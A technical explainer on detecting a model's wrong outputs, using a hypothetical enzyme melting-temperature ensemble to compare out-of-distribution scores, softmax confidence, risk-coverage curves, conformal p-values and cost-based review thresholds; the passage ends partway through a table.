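People who use the melting-temperature ensemble want to know which of its temperatures are wrong. Testers have to compare a warning score with a record of actual errors to measure how well it finds them. Many published tests instead check whether a score can separate one dataset from another, which is easier.

### Model scope

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct. If f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the right answer, the scope is

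{x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A predicted temperature is almost never exactly right, so suppose an output counts as wrong only if it is more than 5 degrees off. A perfect error detector would then flag every enzyme outside the ensemble's scope and none inside it. Unlike the training distribution, the scope changes if engineers replace the ensemble with another model.

The scope and the training distribution differ in two ways. First, a model can be right about an out-of-distribution input. The ensemble's prediction of 54 °C for the unseen enzyme family may well be within 5 degrees of the truth, and flagging it would then waste a laboratory measurement. Second, an OOD score that works as intended still accepts familiar inputs with wrong outputs, such as the enzyme that melts at 51 °C but was predicted to melt at 63 °C.

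A classifier is always wrong on inputs from classes it has no label for, so flagging those inputs never rejects a correct output. However, this doesn't catch errors on familiar inputs.

### Risk and coverage for ten enzymes

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a score finds errors. Coverage is the share of outputs the user accepts, and risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. To draw the curve, a tester sorts the outputs from the lowest warning score to the highest, accepts them one at a time and records the risk after each.

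Suppose a laboratory has measured ten enzymes, six from familiar families and four from foreign ones. The ensemble's predictions were wrong for two of the familiar enzymes and one of the foreign ones. The table shows the order in which the laboratory would accept the predictions under each of two scores.

| Accepted so far | Next by predictive uncertainty | Risk | Next by OOD score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
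| 1 | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 2 | right (foreign) | 0% | wrong | 50% |
| 3 | right | 0% | right | 33% |
| 4 | right | 0% | right | 25% |
| 5 | right (foreign) | 0% | wrong | 40% |
| 6 | wrong | 17% | right | 33% |
| 7 | right | 14% | right (foreign) | 29% |
| 8 | right (foreign) | 13% | right (foreign) | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 22% | wrong (foreign) | 33% |
| 10 | wrong (foreign) | 30% | right (foreign) | 30% |

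A user who accepts five outputs gets no errors with predictive uncertainty and two with the OOD score. The area under the curve, which is the average of the ten risks, is 9.6% for predictive uncertainty and 29.9% for the OOD score. Accepting the enzymes in random order would give 30% on average. Even a perfect ordering would give 6.5%, because the last three outputs accepted would still be wrong.

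However, the OOD score ranks all four foreign enzymes last, so its AUROC for detecting them is 1, compared with 0.625 for predictive uncertainty. For separating wrong outputs from right ones, the AUROC is 0.48 for the OOD score and 0.90 for predictive uncertainty. A tester can calculate the AUROC for detecting foreign inputs without knowing whether any output was right, so a high value is weak evidence that the score finds errors unless the foreign inputs are also the ones the model gets wrong.

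### A perfect out-of-distribution detector

Real OOD detectors make mistakes, and Li and colleagues argue that most of them measure something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues avoided both problems by simulating a perfect detector. They knew which dataset each image came from, so they could flag every out-of-distribution image, accept every in-distribution one, and count how many of the network's errors this caught.

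The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers as in-distribution datasets. Each had nine out-of-distribution counterparts. Of each nine, three contained new classes, three contained the in-distribution images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. Testing all 27 pairs with two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 tests.

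Recall is the share of the network's errors that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that the network got wrong. On the new classes, precision was 1 by definition. The median recall over these 18 tests was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for the altered and adversarial images, and so was precision, because the network classified many of those images correctly.

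Even a recall near 0.93 depends on the test containing many foreign images. Suppose a network is right about 93.7% of familiar images, and a test contains 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 foreign ones from new classes. The network makes 1,063 errors and the perfect detector catches 1,000 of them, for a recall of 0.94. If only 10 of every 1,000 images are foreign, the network makes about 72 errors and the detector catches 10, for a recall of 0.14. Most services probably receive a much smaller share of foreign inputs than a benchmark contains, so errors on familiar inputs matter most for them.

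The researchers also compared six real detectors, which they call monitors, in all 54 tests. Two used the network's features: the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes around the training features and flags anything outside them. The other four were softmax confidence, energy, and a version of each with ReAct, which clips unusually high feature values first. The rankings depended on whether the task was to find errors or foreign images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for foreign images, and ReAct's benefit was easiest to see for errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore get the wrong one for catching errors.

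A monitor meant to recognise inputs that the model handles correctly shouldn't have the model's mistakes in its reference set. One ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out misclassified training images when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the monitor's average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but consistent across the tests, and leaving the images out takes almost no work.

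### How bright is out-of-distribution?

For altered images, someone has to decide how much alteration makes an image out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this difficulty by brightening CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The table gives the accuracy they measured for a ResNet. The last two columns are calculated from that accuracy, assuming a test with equal numbers of original and brightened images and a perfect detector that flags all the brightened ones.

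| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Recall for errors | Precision for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

At factor 2, the network makes three times as many errors as on the originals but is still right four times out of five. If these images count as out-of-distribution, the perfect detector rejects about four correct outputs for every error it catches. If they count as in-distribution, it accepts all the outputs, nearly 20% of which are wrong. Which is better depends on how much errors and rejections harm the user.

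Only the training images are indisputably in-distribution, so test images from the original dataset are not a firm standard either. Guérin and colleagues cite work showing that nearly every new image lies outside the region that the training images enclose, because images have so many dimensions.

They suggest a definition without this ambiguity, which calls a set of images out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user has chosen. The label then describes a whole set and a particular model, so it is useful for noticing that a deployed model is getting worse but can't be used to classify a single enzyme.

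### Softmax confidence against its rivals

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested uncertainty scores and OOD scores on the same task of ranking a classifier's outputs so that the wrong ones come last. Until then, separate research fields had tested their own methods differently. The study used six image datasets, including photographs from wildlife cameras and microscope images of tissue. It tested the scores on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen kinds of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) and new classes.

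No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across this range. Softmax confidence, either plain or averaged over Monte Carlo dropout passes, was best or close to best on all the ordinary test sets and all the shifts except new classes. These are some of the areas under the risk-coverage curve for a vision transformer, a type of image network, which had trained on ImageNet first:

| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
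|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, ordinary images | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen kinds of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers, digits left out of training | 14.7% | 12.4% |

The Mahalanobis distance did better on the new classes in the last two rows, the task it was designed for. Elsewhere it let through more errors, sometimes twice as many. Even on new classes, the test favored OOD scores, because Jaeger and colleagues left out the classifier's errors on familiar images to keep the focus on the new classes. Guérin and colleagues prefer to test foreign images and errors on familiar images together, which is closer to the conditions of deployment.

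The two versions of softmax confidence can give very different results, so a recommendation to use softmax confidence is incomplete without the version. On tissue images that differed from the training images, the transformer had an area of 6.3% with plain softmax confidence and 30.4% with the dropout version.

In earlier work, rounding may also have made the baseline look worse than it is. Computers usually store confidences as 32-bit numbers, which can't distinguish 0.99999999 from 1. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, 82% of the confidences were rounded to exactly 1, so they could no longer be ranked against each other. The AUROC for finding errors was 0.859 with 32 bits and 0.949 with 64. Any comparison in which a new method beats a 32-bit softmax baseline on a very accurate network is therefore worth rechecking.

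Results were similar for medical images. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, CT slices of organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The scores included softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and two methods that use the network's features. None of the others consistently outperformed softmax confidence. This was also true with two other network designs, though that comparison included only the scores that didn't need special training.

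The ensembles improved the classifiers, raising accuracy on kidney cells, for example, from 66.3% to 68.2%. But they were not consistently better at telling their remaining errors from their correct outputs. TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class, fell well behind on kidney cells and chest X-rays. In both datasets the classes overlapped in the network's features, so distances between them were not very informative.

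The AUROC for finding errors was above 0.75 on every dataset, which is much better than guessing. But Bernhardt and colleagues found that the scores still missed many errors on most datasets when they allowed false alarms on 20% of the correct outputs.

Part of the shortfall may be impossible to remove. Suppose a classifier's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across cases, and its confidence equals that chance. Nobody could build a better score from the same information, but some outputs with a 90% chance of being right will be wrong, and some with a 30% chance will be right. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Bernhardt and colleagues got 0.82 when they simulated 10,000 such cases to make a point about calibration. On real datasets the highest achievable AUROC is unknown, so an AUROC of 0.8 could mean a poor score or a nearly perfect one.

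### Two ways to keep score

The two studies disagree about how to measure success. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk-coverage curves because a more accurate model gets a lower curve even if its score is no better at ranking outputs. Jaeger and colleagues object to relying on AUROC because some methods change the classifier, which changes the set of errors to be found. A method that makes a classifier worse could raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot.

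On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, a network that learns to estimate the probability a classifier gives to the right class, had a better AUROC for finding errors than softmax confidence averaged over dropout passes. But training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate. The area under the risk-coverage curve was 6.7% with dropout and 7.3% with ConfidNet, so a user would have received fewer wrong outputs with dropout.

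Both sides are right about different decisions. An engineer choosing a score for the melting-temperature ensemble she already has can use AUROC, because the ensemble's errors are the same whichever score she picks. An engineer choosing between whole systems should compare risk-coverage curves.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) supports the earlier finding for ordinary test images. It compared 22 scores on four image datasets. Softmax confidence and similar scores based on class probabilities were the best at finding errors on familiar images, on both types of network.

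Other scores did best as the images became less like the training data. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best on images that differed mildly from the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features did best on images that differed greatly. On vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of an image's features can't be reconstructed from a few main directions. Engineers usually have to choose a score without knowing the shift in advance.

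Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to avoid this problem by predicting good scores from the geometry of a network's training features, without any foreign images. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and used it to shortlist about eight of 22 scores for another. The best score on the shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the best available score than the strongest single choice did, but this comparison assumes that an engineer would pick the best of the eight. For ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

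Two other papers summarize the literature in the same way. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a 2023 study for the claim that softmax confidence remains the best score across many datasets and networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that careful evaluations have rarely found elaborate alternatives to be better, and that no score was consistently best in a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift. These statements show what researchers still believe, but they add little new evidence because they restate older experiments.

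*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to softmax confidence. A network computes softmax confidence from its features, but some changes in those features leave the confidence the same. The paper's method, CANARY, checks whether the part of the features that doesn't affect softmax confidence is typical of the predicted class. Choosing its settings requires only in-distribution data.

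Across five networks, CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests under shift. The tests measured the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the area under the curve minus the lowest area possible at the model's accuracy. In the ten-enzyme example, the excess area for predictive uncertainty is 9.6 − 6.5 = 3.1 percentage points. The largest gains came on natural shifts, such as photographs of household objects from odd angles, and gains were larger where softmax confidence had done worse.

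If other groups confirm this result, softmax confidence will no longer be the score that no other score consistently beats. The count of 382 includes ties, so it shows that CANARY is safe to add, but not how much it helps. CANARY also combines class-specific feature information with a classifier's outputs, so it doesn't directly apply to a temperature predictor, which has no classes.

### A density that tracks errors

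The log-densities that Graber and colleagues computed for protein complexes closely followed the errors of GEMS, a separate model trained on the same data to predict binding strength. This is somewhat surprising, since density is calculated without using the model's output.

The comparison used the eight sets of complexes that the log-densities had ranked correctly. Sets with a lower median log-density had larger errors. The correlation between median log-density and mean absolute error was −0.880, and the correlation between median log-density and R², the share of the variation in binding strength that the predictions explain, was 0.750. Among individual complexes, errors grew roughly exponentially as the log-density fell.

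Several features of the test help explain such a strong link. Both models learned from the same complexes, so the same kinds of complexes were unfamiliar to both. The sets ranged from no shift to the removal of entire protein families, so density was tested over a wide range of familiarity. Every complex has a true binding strength, and GEMS evidently predicts it less accurately the further the complex is from the training data. Even the smallest set contained 204 complexes, so averaging smoothed out most of the unexpected results for individual complexes.

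A correlation over eight points is imprecise. By the usual formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to −0.98. It is also evidence that density can identify families with many errors, which is easier than finding the wrong outputs within a family. The correlation excludes the ninth set, where the density score was misleading because the complexes were simple. An engineer with a new protein family wouldn't know in advance whether to exclude it.

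Graber and colleagues support the link with a mathematical bound. Let L be the negative log-density of a complex, L̄ its average over in-distribution complexes and σ² a limit on its variance. Suppose there is a curve φ that never falls as L rises and that caps the error of almost every complex. Then, for an in-distribution complex and any margin α,

P(error > φ(L̄ + α)) ≤ σ²/α².

At most one complex in nine has an error above φ(L̄ + 3σ), where σ is the standard deviation of L. This is because L rarely lies far above its average, and a complex's error can't exceed the cap for that complex's L.

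The difficulty is that the cap can never fall as inputs become less familiar, so one large error on a familiar input raises it for all less familiar ones. If we built such a curve for the melting-temperature ensemble, the familiar enzyme that was 12 degrees off would raise the cap to at least 12 degrees for every enzyme with a lower density. The bound would still be true, but it would tell users little. It is informative only where familiar inputs rarely produce large errors, so a tester has to find out how often they do.

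### Sorting doubtful cases by cause

A single score can't show whether an output is doubtful because the input is unlike the training data or because the model handles that kind of input badly despite having trained on similar ones. *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) sorts a classifier's uncertain cases into three groups.

The method measures how close a new input's features are to those of known examples. It gives each known example a weight that shrinks with distance and averages the weights, which yields a density. Take the classifier that predicts whether an enzyme survives an hour at 60 °C, and suppose it says that a new enzyme survives. The enzyme belongs to these groups:

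- Out-of-distribution, if its density among the training examples is lower than that of any training example.
- Boundary, if it is close to enzymes in a validation set that unfold and that the classifier recognised as unfolding.
- Often misclassified, if it is close to validation enzymes that unfold but that the classifier wrongly called survivors.

An enzyme can be in both of the last two groups. The engineer sets the threshold for "often misclassified" so that it flags as many validation cases as the classifier gets wrong.

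The likely remedy differs by group. Foreign cases need labelled data from the same region. Boundary cases may need only some fine-tuning, since a small shift of the boundary can put them on the correct side. "Often misclassified" cases far from any boundary probably need different features or a different model.

Sun and colleagues tested the sorting on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as foreign inputs. It found all the clothing with no false alarms. Its precision and recall were 0.959 and 0.963 for the ambiguous digits, and 0.918 and 0.932 for cases the classifier would get wrong.

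That last test contained equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, which makes precision higher than it would be if errors were rarer. At the same detection rates, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would have a precision of about 0.37, meaning nearly two of every three alarms would be false. Images of clothing also look very different from digits, which probably makes them easier to detect than most foreign inputs. On messier data, a single odd training example with a very low density could make the threshold for foreign inputs too lenient.

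The 5% of cases that an ensemble was most uncertain about were almost all clothing. Monte Carlo dropout was poor at finding clothing, and some clothing was among the cases it was most certain about. The researchers suggest that extreme inputs can saturate a network, so that it returns the same output whichever units dropout switches off.

Of the methods in this section, the "often misclassified" group comes closest to flagging the enzyme at 63 °C, because it uses a record of past errors. A version for temperatures could flag the enzyme if the validation set contained similar enzymes with a destabilising change, the ensemble had overestimated them too, and the features distinguished them from their stable relatives. Sun and colleagues leave the extension from classes to numbers for future work.

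### Shifts that nobody has sampled

Defenders of OOD tests can reply that a record of errors covers only enzymes already measured. If a laboratory measures 60 enzymes from a family and finds no wrong outputs, it can be about 95% confident that the model's error rate for that family is below 5%, but it learns nothing about a new family. An OOD score can flag an enzyme from the new family as unlike those already measured, without predicting how the model might fail on it.

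OOD tests also use foreign datasets that somebody picked in advance, so they sample future shifts no better than tests of error detection do. Guérin and colleagues point out that once a tester has a labelled foreign dataset, checking the model's outputs on it takes little extra work. A score that detects wildlife photographs as OOD may miss a later shift just as easily as a score that detects the model's errors on those photographs.

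OOD tests remain useful when foreign inputs are available but correct answers are not. For example, public databases contain many enzyme families with no measured melting temperatures. An engineer can test whether a score flags these families as foreign, but she can't test whether it detects errors until a laboratory measures the temperatures. If she replaces the predictor, the OOD results stay valid for scores that don't use it, such as density, while the records of errors become invalid because the new model has a different scope.

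Flagging a foreign input can also be useful when the output is right. The ensemble's predictions for the first few enzymes of a new family may be within 5 degrees by luck, and the laboratory can't tell whether they are until it has measured more of the family. The flag means that the tested error rate no longer applies. An OOD test can show how reliably a score gives that warning, but to claim that the score catches wrong outputs, a developer still has to test it on outputs whose errors are known.

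## Deciding whether to trust an output

Once the ensemble returns a temperature, the laboratory has to decide whether to use it, check it or discard it. The three scores are most useful when an engineer reads them together, because they point to different remedies. For example, noisy measurements are a reason to measure again, while a strange input may be a copying mistake that is quick to fix.

### Reading the scores in order

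For each enzyme, the engineer can make three checks:

1. Compare the case with the reference set. If the anomaly score is high, inspect the record before going on.
2. Compare the input with the training data. If the OOD score is high, treat the ensemble's error bar as untested.
3. Read the predictive uncertainty and decide whether the range of temperatures is narrow enough for the purpose.

The anomaly check comes first because it can reveal that the input is wrong. The letters A, C, G and T of a DNA sequence also stand for four amino acids, so a customer who pastes a gene into the protein field still gets a melting temperature. A protein made of only those four amino acids would be very unusual among natural enzymes, so the check can catch the mistake. The other two scores change once the customer supplies the right sequence, so there is little point in interpreting them earlier.

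The OOD check comes before the uncertainty estimate because engineers usually test error bars only on familiar inputs, and good calibration on those inputs is weak evidence of good calibration on a new enzyme family. An engineer who reads "54 ± 2 °C" first may trust a range that nobody has checked on enzymes of that kind.

NVIDIA recommends a growth ratio, which divides the factor by which uncertainty grows on unfamiliar inputs by the factor by which error grows. If the ensemble's typical error rises from 3 to 9 degrees on new families, but its standard deviation rises only from 3 to 4.5 degrees, the ratio is 1.5/3 = 0.5, and the error bars are half as wide as they should be. Recalibrating on familiar enzymes can't fix this, because multiplying every standard deviation by the same number leaves the ratio at 0.5. To measure the ratio, the laboratory needs some unfamiliar enzymes with known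 temperatures.

If engineers apply the procedure mechanically, they will discard correct outputs on new inputs. Suppose 80 of the ensemble's 100 predictions for a new family are within 5 degrees of the truth. Refusing all 100 avoids 20 errors but discards 80 useful predictions, and new enzymes are often the ones a laboratory most wants to know about. The perfect detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated also discarded correct outputs on mildly brightened images. An OOD alarm should therefore raise the engineer's estimate of the chance of error, and the engineer should then decide what to do based on how much harm an error would do.

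### Eight combinations of scores

If each of the three scores is high or low, there are eight combinations. The reference set is a large database of natural enzymes, as in the table of four enzymes.

| Anomaly | OOD | Uncertainty | Likely meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | Ordinary enzyme of a familiar kind | Accept |
| low | low | high | Familiar kind, but measurements scatter or the networks disagree | Report an interval; measure again if it is too wide |
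| low | high | low | Natural family absent from the training data; the networks extend the same pattern to it | Collect labels for part of the family before relying on the error bar |
| low | high | high | Natural family absent from the training data; the networks extend different patterns | Use a fallback, such as a laboratory measurement, and collect labels |
| high | low | low | Rare variant that the training data cover | Inspect the data; accept if the record is right |
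| high | low | high | Rare variant with few or conflicting measurements | Inspect the data, then measure again |
| high | high | low | Corrupted record or a new kind of protein; the networks' agreement means little | Inspect the data; use a fallback if the record is right |
| high | high | high | Corrupted record or a new kind of protein, and the networks disagree | Inspect the data; use a fallback and collect labels if the record is right |

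These are the most likely explanations, but any of them can be wrong. For example, a high OOD score may come from a peculiarity of the sequence that doesn't affect the enzyme's melting temperature. When a familiar enzyme has high uncertainty, the engineer can repeat the measurement if most of the variance is noise, or measure the enzyme's relatives if most of it is disagreement.

A high OOD score with low uncertainty is the most misleading combination, because the output looks precise. Testing the ensemble on 60 enzymes from a family with this combination, as in the earlier example, is worthwhile if the family has thousands of members, but a laboratory that expects only 60 enzymes from the family may as well measure them all.

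Three low scores do not guarantee a correct output. All three were low for the enzyme whose melting temperature the ensemble predicted as 63 °C and the laboratory measured as 51 °C. The scores also miss some kinds of problems. If the instrument used to collect the training data read 2 degrees too high, the ensemble learned that bias, and its predictions will be too high even for the most familiar enzymes. If a customer plans to use the enzyme in a strong detergent, an accurate melting temperature for the laboratory's solution may still be the wrong number to rely on.

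To estimate how many errors get through, the laboratory can measure a random sample of the outputs it accepted. If 6 out of 200 are wrong, the error rate is about 3%, although the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 6%. This estimate is much more useful to users for planning than a message that all checks passed.

### Setting a threshold from costs

The word "high" in the table needs a numerical threshold. Suppose that using a wrong temperature causes a loss of 100 units, in whatever unit the laboratory prefers, and that a review takes 5 units and always finds the error. Accepting an output with a chance of error p then causes an average loss of 100p. This exceeds 5 when p is above 5%, so the laboratory should review outputs above that threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. If a review finds only 80% of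 errors, it saves an average of 80 units per wrong output, and the threshold rises to 5/80, or 6.25%.

A predicted standard deviation is not a chance of error, so the engineer first has to convert it. She can group enzymes with known temperatures by their predicted standard deviation and count the wrong outputs in each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 enzymes:

| Predicted standard deviation | Outputs | Wrong | Share wrong |
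|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 °C | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| 2 to 4 °C | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| 4 to 6 °C | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| above 6 °C | 100 | 25 | 25% |

With a threshold of 4 °C, the laboratory accepts 700 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and reviews 300. The wrong outputs cost 2,000 and the reviews cost 1,500, for a total of 3,500. Accepting everything would cost 6,300 and reviewing everything 5,000. The threshold is uncertain, because 12 errors in 300 outputs are compatible with a true error rate between about 2% and 7%. If the costs are large, measuring more enzymes near the threshold is worthwhile.

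The threshold also depends on how the predicted temperature will be used. A laboratory that uses predictions only to decide which enzymes to test first might put the cost of an error at 10. It should then review an output only if the chance of error exceeds 50%. Since 20% of the predictions for the new family are wrong, the laboratory could use them without review.

### Conformal p-values

For OOD and anomaly scores, engineers often have too few bad cases to build such a table. They can still control how often ordinary cases set off an alarm. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how to do this with any score. The engineer holds back n reference cases that she did not use to build the score, and counts how many of them are at least as extreme as the new case. The conformal p-value is

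p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 reference cases are at least as extreme as the new enzyme, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. An ordinary enzyme has at most a 0.5% chance of getting a p-value that low. The probability that the new enzyme is ordinary also depends on how common bad cases are, so it is not necessarily 0.5%.

If the engineer flags every enzyme with a p-value of 0.05 or less, she flags at most 5% of ordinary enzymes on average, however poor the score is. But a useless score would also flag only about 5% of the bad cases, and catching more of them at the same threshold requires a better score.

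The calculation assumes that the reference cases and an ordinary new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new case then has the same chance as any other of being the most extreme. The assumption fails if the laboratory collected its reference cases before changing an instrument, or if the reference cases are mostly bacterial enzymes and customers now send mostly animal ones. It also fails if the engineer used the same cases to build the score, because they will tend to look more ordinary than new cases.

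Even when the assumption holds, the 5% limit is an average over possible reference sets. A set that happens to contain few extreme cases will make too many ordinary enzymes look extreme. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate across reference sets is about 0.7 percentage points for sets of 999 cases and about 2.2 for sets of 99. A laboratory usually has only one reference set and uses it for thousands of decisions, so its false-alarm rate may stay above 5% for all of them. Bates and colleagues therefore offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%, though the adjustment sometimes reduces the number of outliers detected.

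*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that p-values that share a reference set are also dependent. This matters when an engineer combines them to test whether a whole batch is ordinary, for example with Fisher's method, a standard test that adds up their logarithms. The test should raise a false alarm for 5% of ordinary batches, but Bates and colleagues calculate that the rate approaches 20.5% for large batches three times the size of the reference set. They also show how to correct the method.

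### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is bad, and a score detects 95% of the bad cases while flagging 5% of the good ones. For 100,000 cases, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 95 | 5 |
| Good cases | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%, because bad cases are so rare. The score is still informative, since a case that raises an alarm is almost 19 times as likely to be bad as the average case.

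At the costs above, these alarms aren't worth reviewing. Checking all 5,090 costs 25,450 and avoids 95 errors worth 9,500 in total. For 5% of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% without any more bad cases being missed. A stricter threshold usually misses more of them, so the laboratory may need a better score.

Applying a second score to the flagged cases can also help. If it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first score and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it keeps about 90 real alarms and 250 false ones, and the share of real alarms rises to 27%. In practice, an unusual sequence tends to raise several scores at once, so the gain will be smaller, and there is no gain if both scores flag exactly the same cases.

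When a laboratory screens many cases together, it can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the cases it flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k · q/m, where q is the highest rate the laboratory will tolerate. It then flags the first k cases. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still limits the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, even though these depend on one another. This guarantee again holds on average over reference sets.

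The procedure needs a large reference set to find a few bad cases. For 1,000 enzymes and a tolerated rate of 10%, the limits are 0.0001 for the lowest p-value, 0.0002 for the second and so on. With 999 reference cases, no p-value can be lower than 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least ten enzymes reach that value. If only three enzymes in the batch were bad, it would probably miss them all, however extreme they were. With 9,999 reference cases, it could flag a single bad enzyme.

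The false discovery rate is an expected value, so the share of alarms that are false in any one batch can be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on that share that hold for every threshold at once. An engineer could look at the results before choosing a threshold without invalidating the limits.

### Combining scores for one decision

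The engineer may want a single number that says whether to review an output. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, work out what the best such number would be if she knew all the distributions involved. The only choices are to accept an output or reject it, and here rejecting means sending it for review. She should review an input x when

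r(x) + (a − b) · π/(1 − π) · p(x | OOD)/p(x)

exceeds the cost of reviewing a familiar input. In this formula, r(x) is the expected cost of error if the input is familiar, a is the cost of using an output on a foreign input, b is the cost of reviewing a foreign input, and π is the share of inputs that are foreign. The last factor is the density ratio that an ideal OOD score would measure.

Suppose the ensemble is wrong on 40% of foreign enzymes. If an error costs 100 and a review 5, then a is 40 and b is 5. With 1% of enzymes foreign, the density ratio has a weight of 35 · 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.35. If an enzyme has a 2% chance of error when familiar, and a density ten times as high among foreign enzymes as in the training data, its number is 2 + 3.5 = 5.5. This is above 5, although neither part is on its own, so the laboratory should review the output. If only 0.1% of enzymes were foreign, the number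 would be about 2.4 and the laboratory should accept the output.

The formula is a reason to compute the two scores separately and add them only when making the decision. If the share of foreign enzymes or the cost of a review changes, the engineer adjusts one number without changing either score. Franc and colleagues illustrate the benefit on artificial data, where a detector had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones. With two scores, 13.3% of the accepted familiar outputs were wrong, compared with 14.3% and 15.7% for two single-score methods. A third single-score method couldn't meet the limits. With limits like these, the engineer also doesn't need to express errors and reviews in the same unit or know how common foreign inputs are.

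Real scores only approximate the two parts of the formula, and the formula uses the same cost a for all foreign inputs, although some foreign families are harder for the ensemble than others. The formula also only decides between "accept" and "review". The choice among the actions in the table of eight combinations, such as inspecting a record or collecting labels, depends on which part of the sum is large.

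### What merging gains and loses

Some systems report only a merged score. *PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) multiplies an image classifier's confidence by an estimated probability that the image is in-distribution, based on reconstruction error. It adjusts this probability so that the average score matches the classifier's accuracy on familiar images. The result is easy to read as the chance that the classifier is right, but a score of 0.45 could come from a confidence of 0.9 and an in-distribution probability of 0.5, which suggests an unfamiliar image, or from the reverse, which suggests an ambiguous one.

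In two of their tests, the merged score was excellent at separating correct outputs from foreign images but weaker at separating correct from wrong outputs on familiar ones. The foreign images showed an inhabited moon to a classifier trained on an uninhabited one, and a pavilion to a classifier trained on the woods and lawns of a park. These are the AUROCs:

| Images | Correct outputs compared with | PaRCE | Ensemble | Confidence with temperature scaling |
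|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | foreign images | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Moon | wrong outputs on familiar images | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Park | foreign images | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Park | wrong outputs on familiar images | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The multiplication probably explains part of this. If the in-distribution probability varies among familiar images for reasons unrelated to error, multiplying by it adds noise to a confidence score that would have ranked them well. On a third dataset, of German speed-limit signs, the merged score and temperature-scaled confidence did equally well at both tasks.

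A more flexible approach is to train a second model to predict the size of the error from several signals. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, June 2026) describes such a system for an ensemble of neural networks that predicts the nitrogen oxides a gas turbine emits. Emissions measurements were available for only one of the 57 turbines. The error model, a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, predicts the error from four signals: the Mahalanobis distance of the network's features from the training data, the predictive uncertainty, the epistemic part of that uncertainty, and a confidence value that the networks learn from their own past errors. The system then converts the expected error to a trust score from 0 to 100.

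In the paper's main result, the mean absolute error fell from 0.202 for all predictions to 0.070 for the 10% with the highest learned confidence. This shows that learned confidence ranks errors well on the one turbine with measurements. Potts and colleagues selected those predictions using learned confidence alone, not the trust score, so the result isn't evidence for merging.

The evidence for the trust score itself is thinner:

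| Trust | Predictions, measured turbine | Mean error | Mean distance | Predictions, other turbines | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 5.49 | 111,652 | 6.07 |
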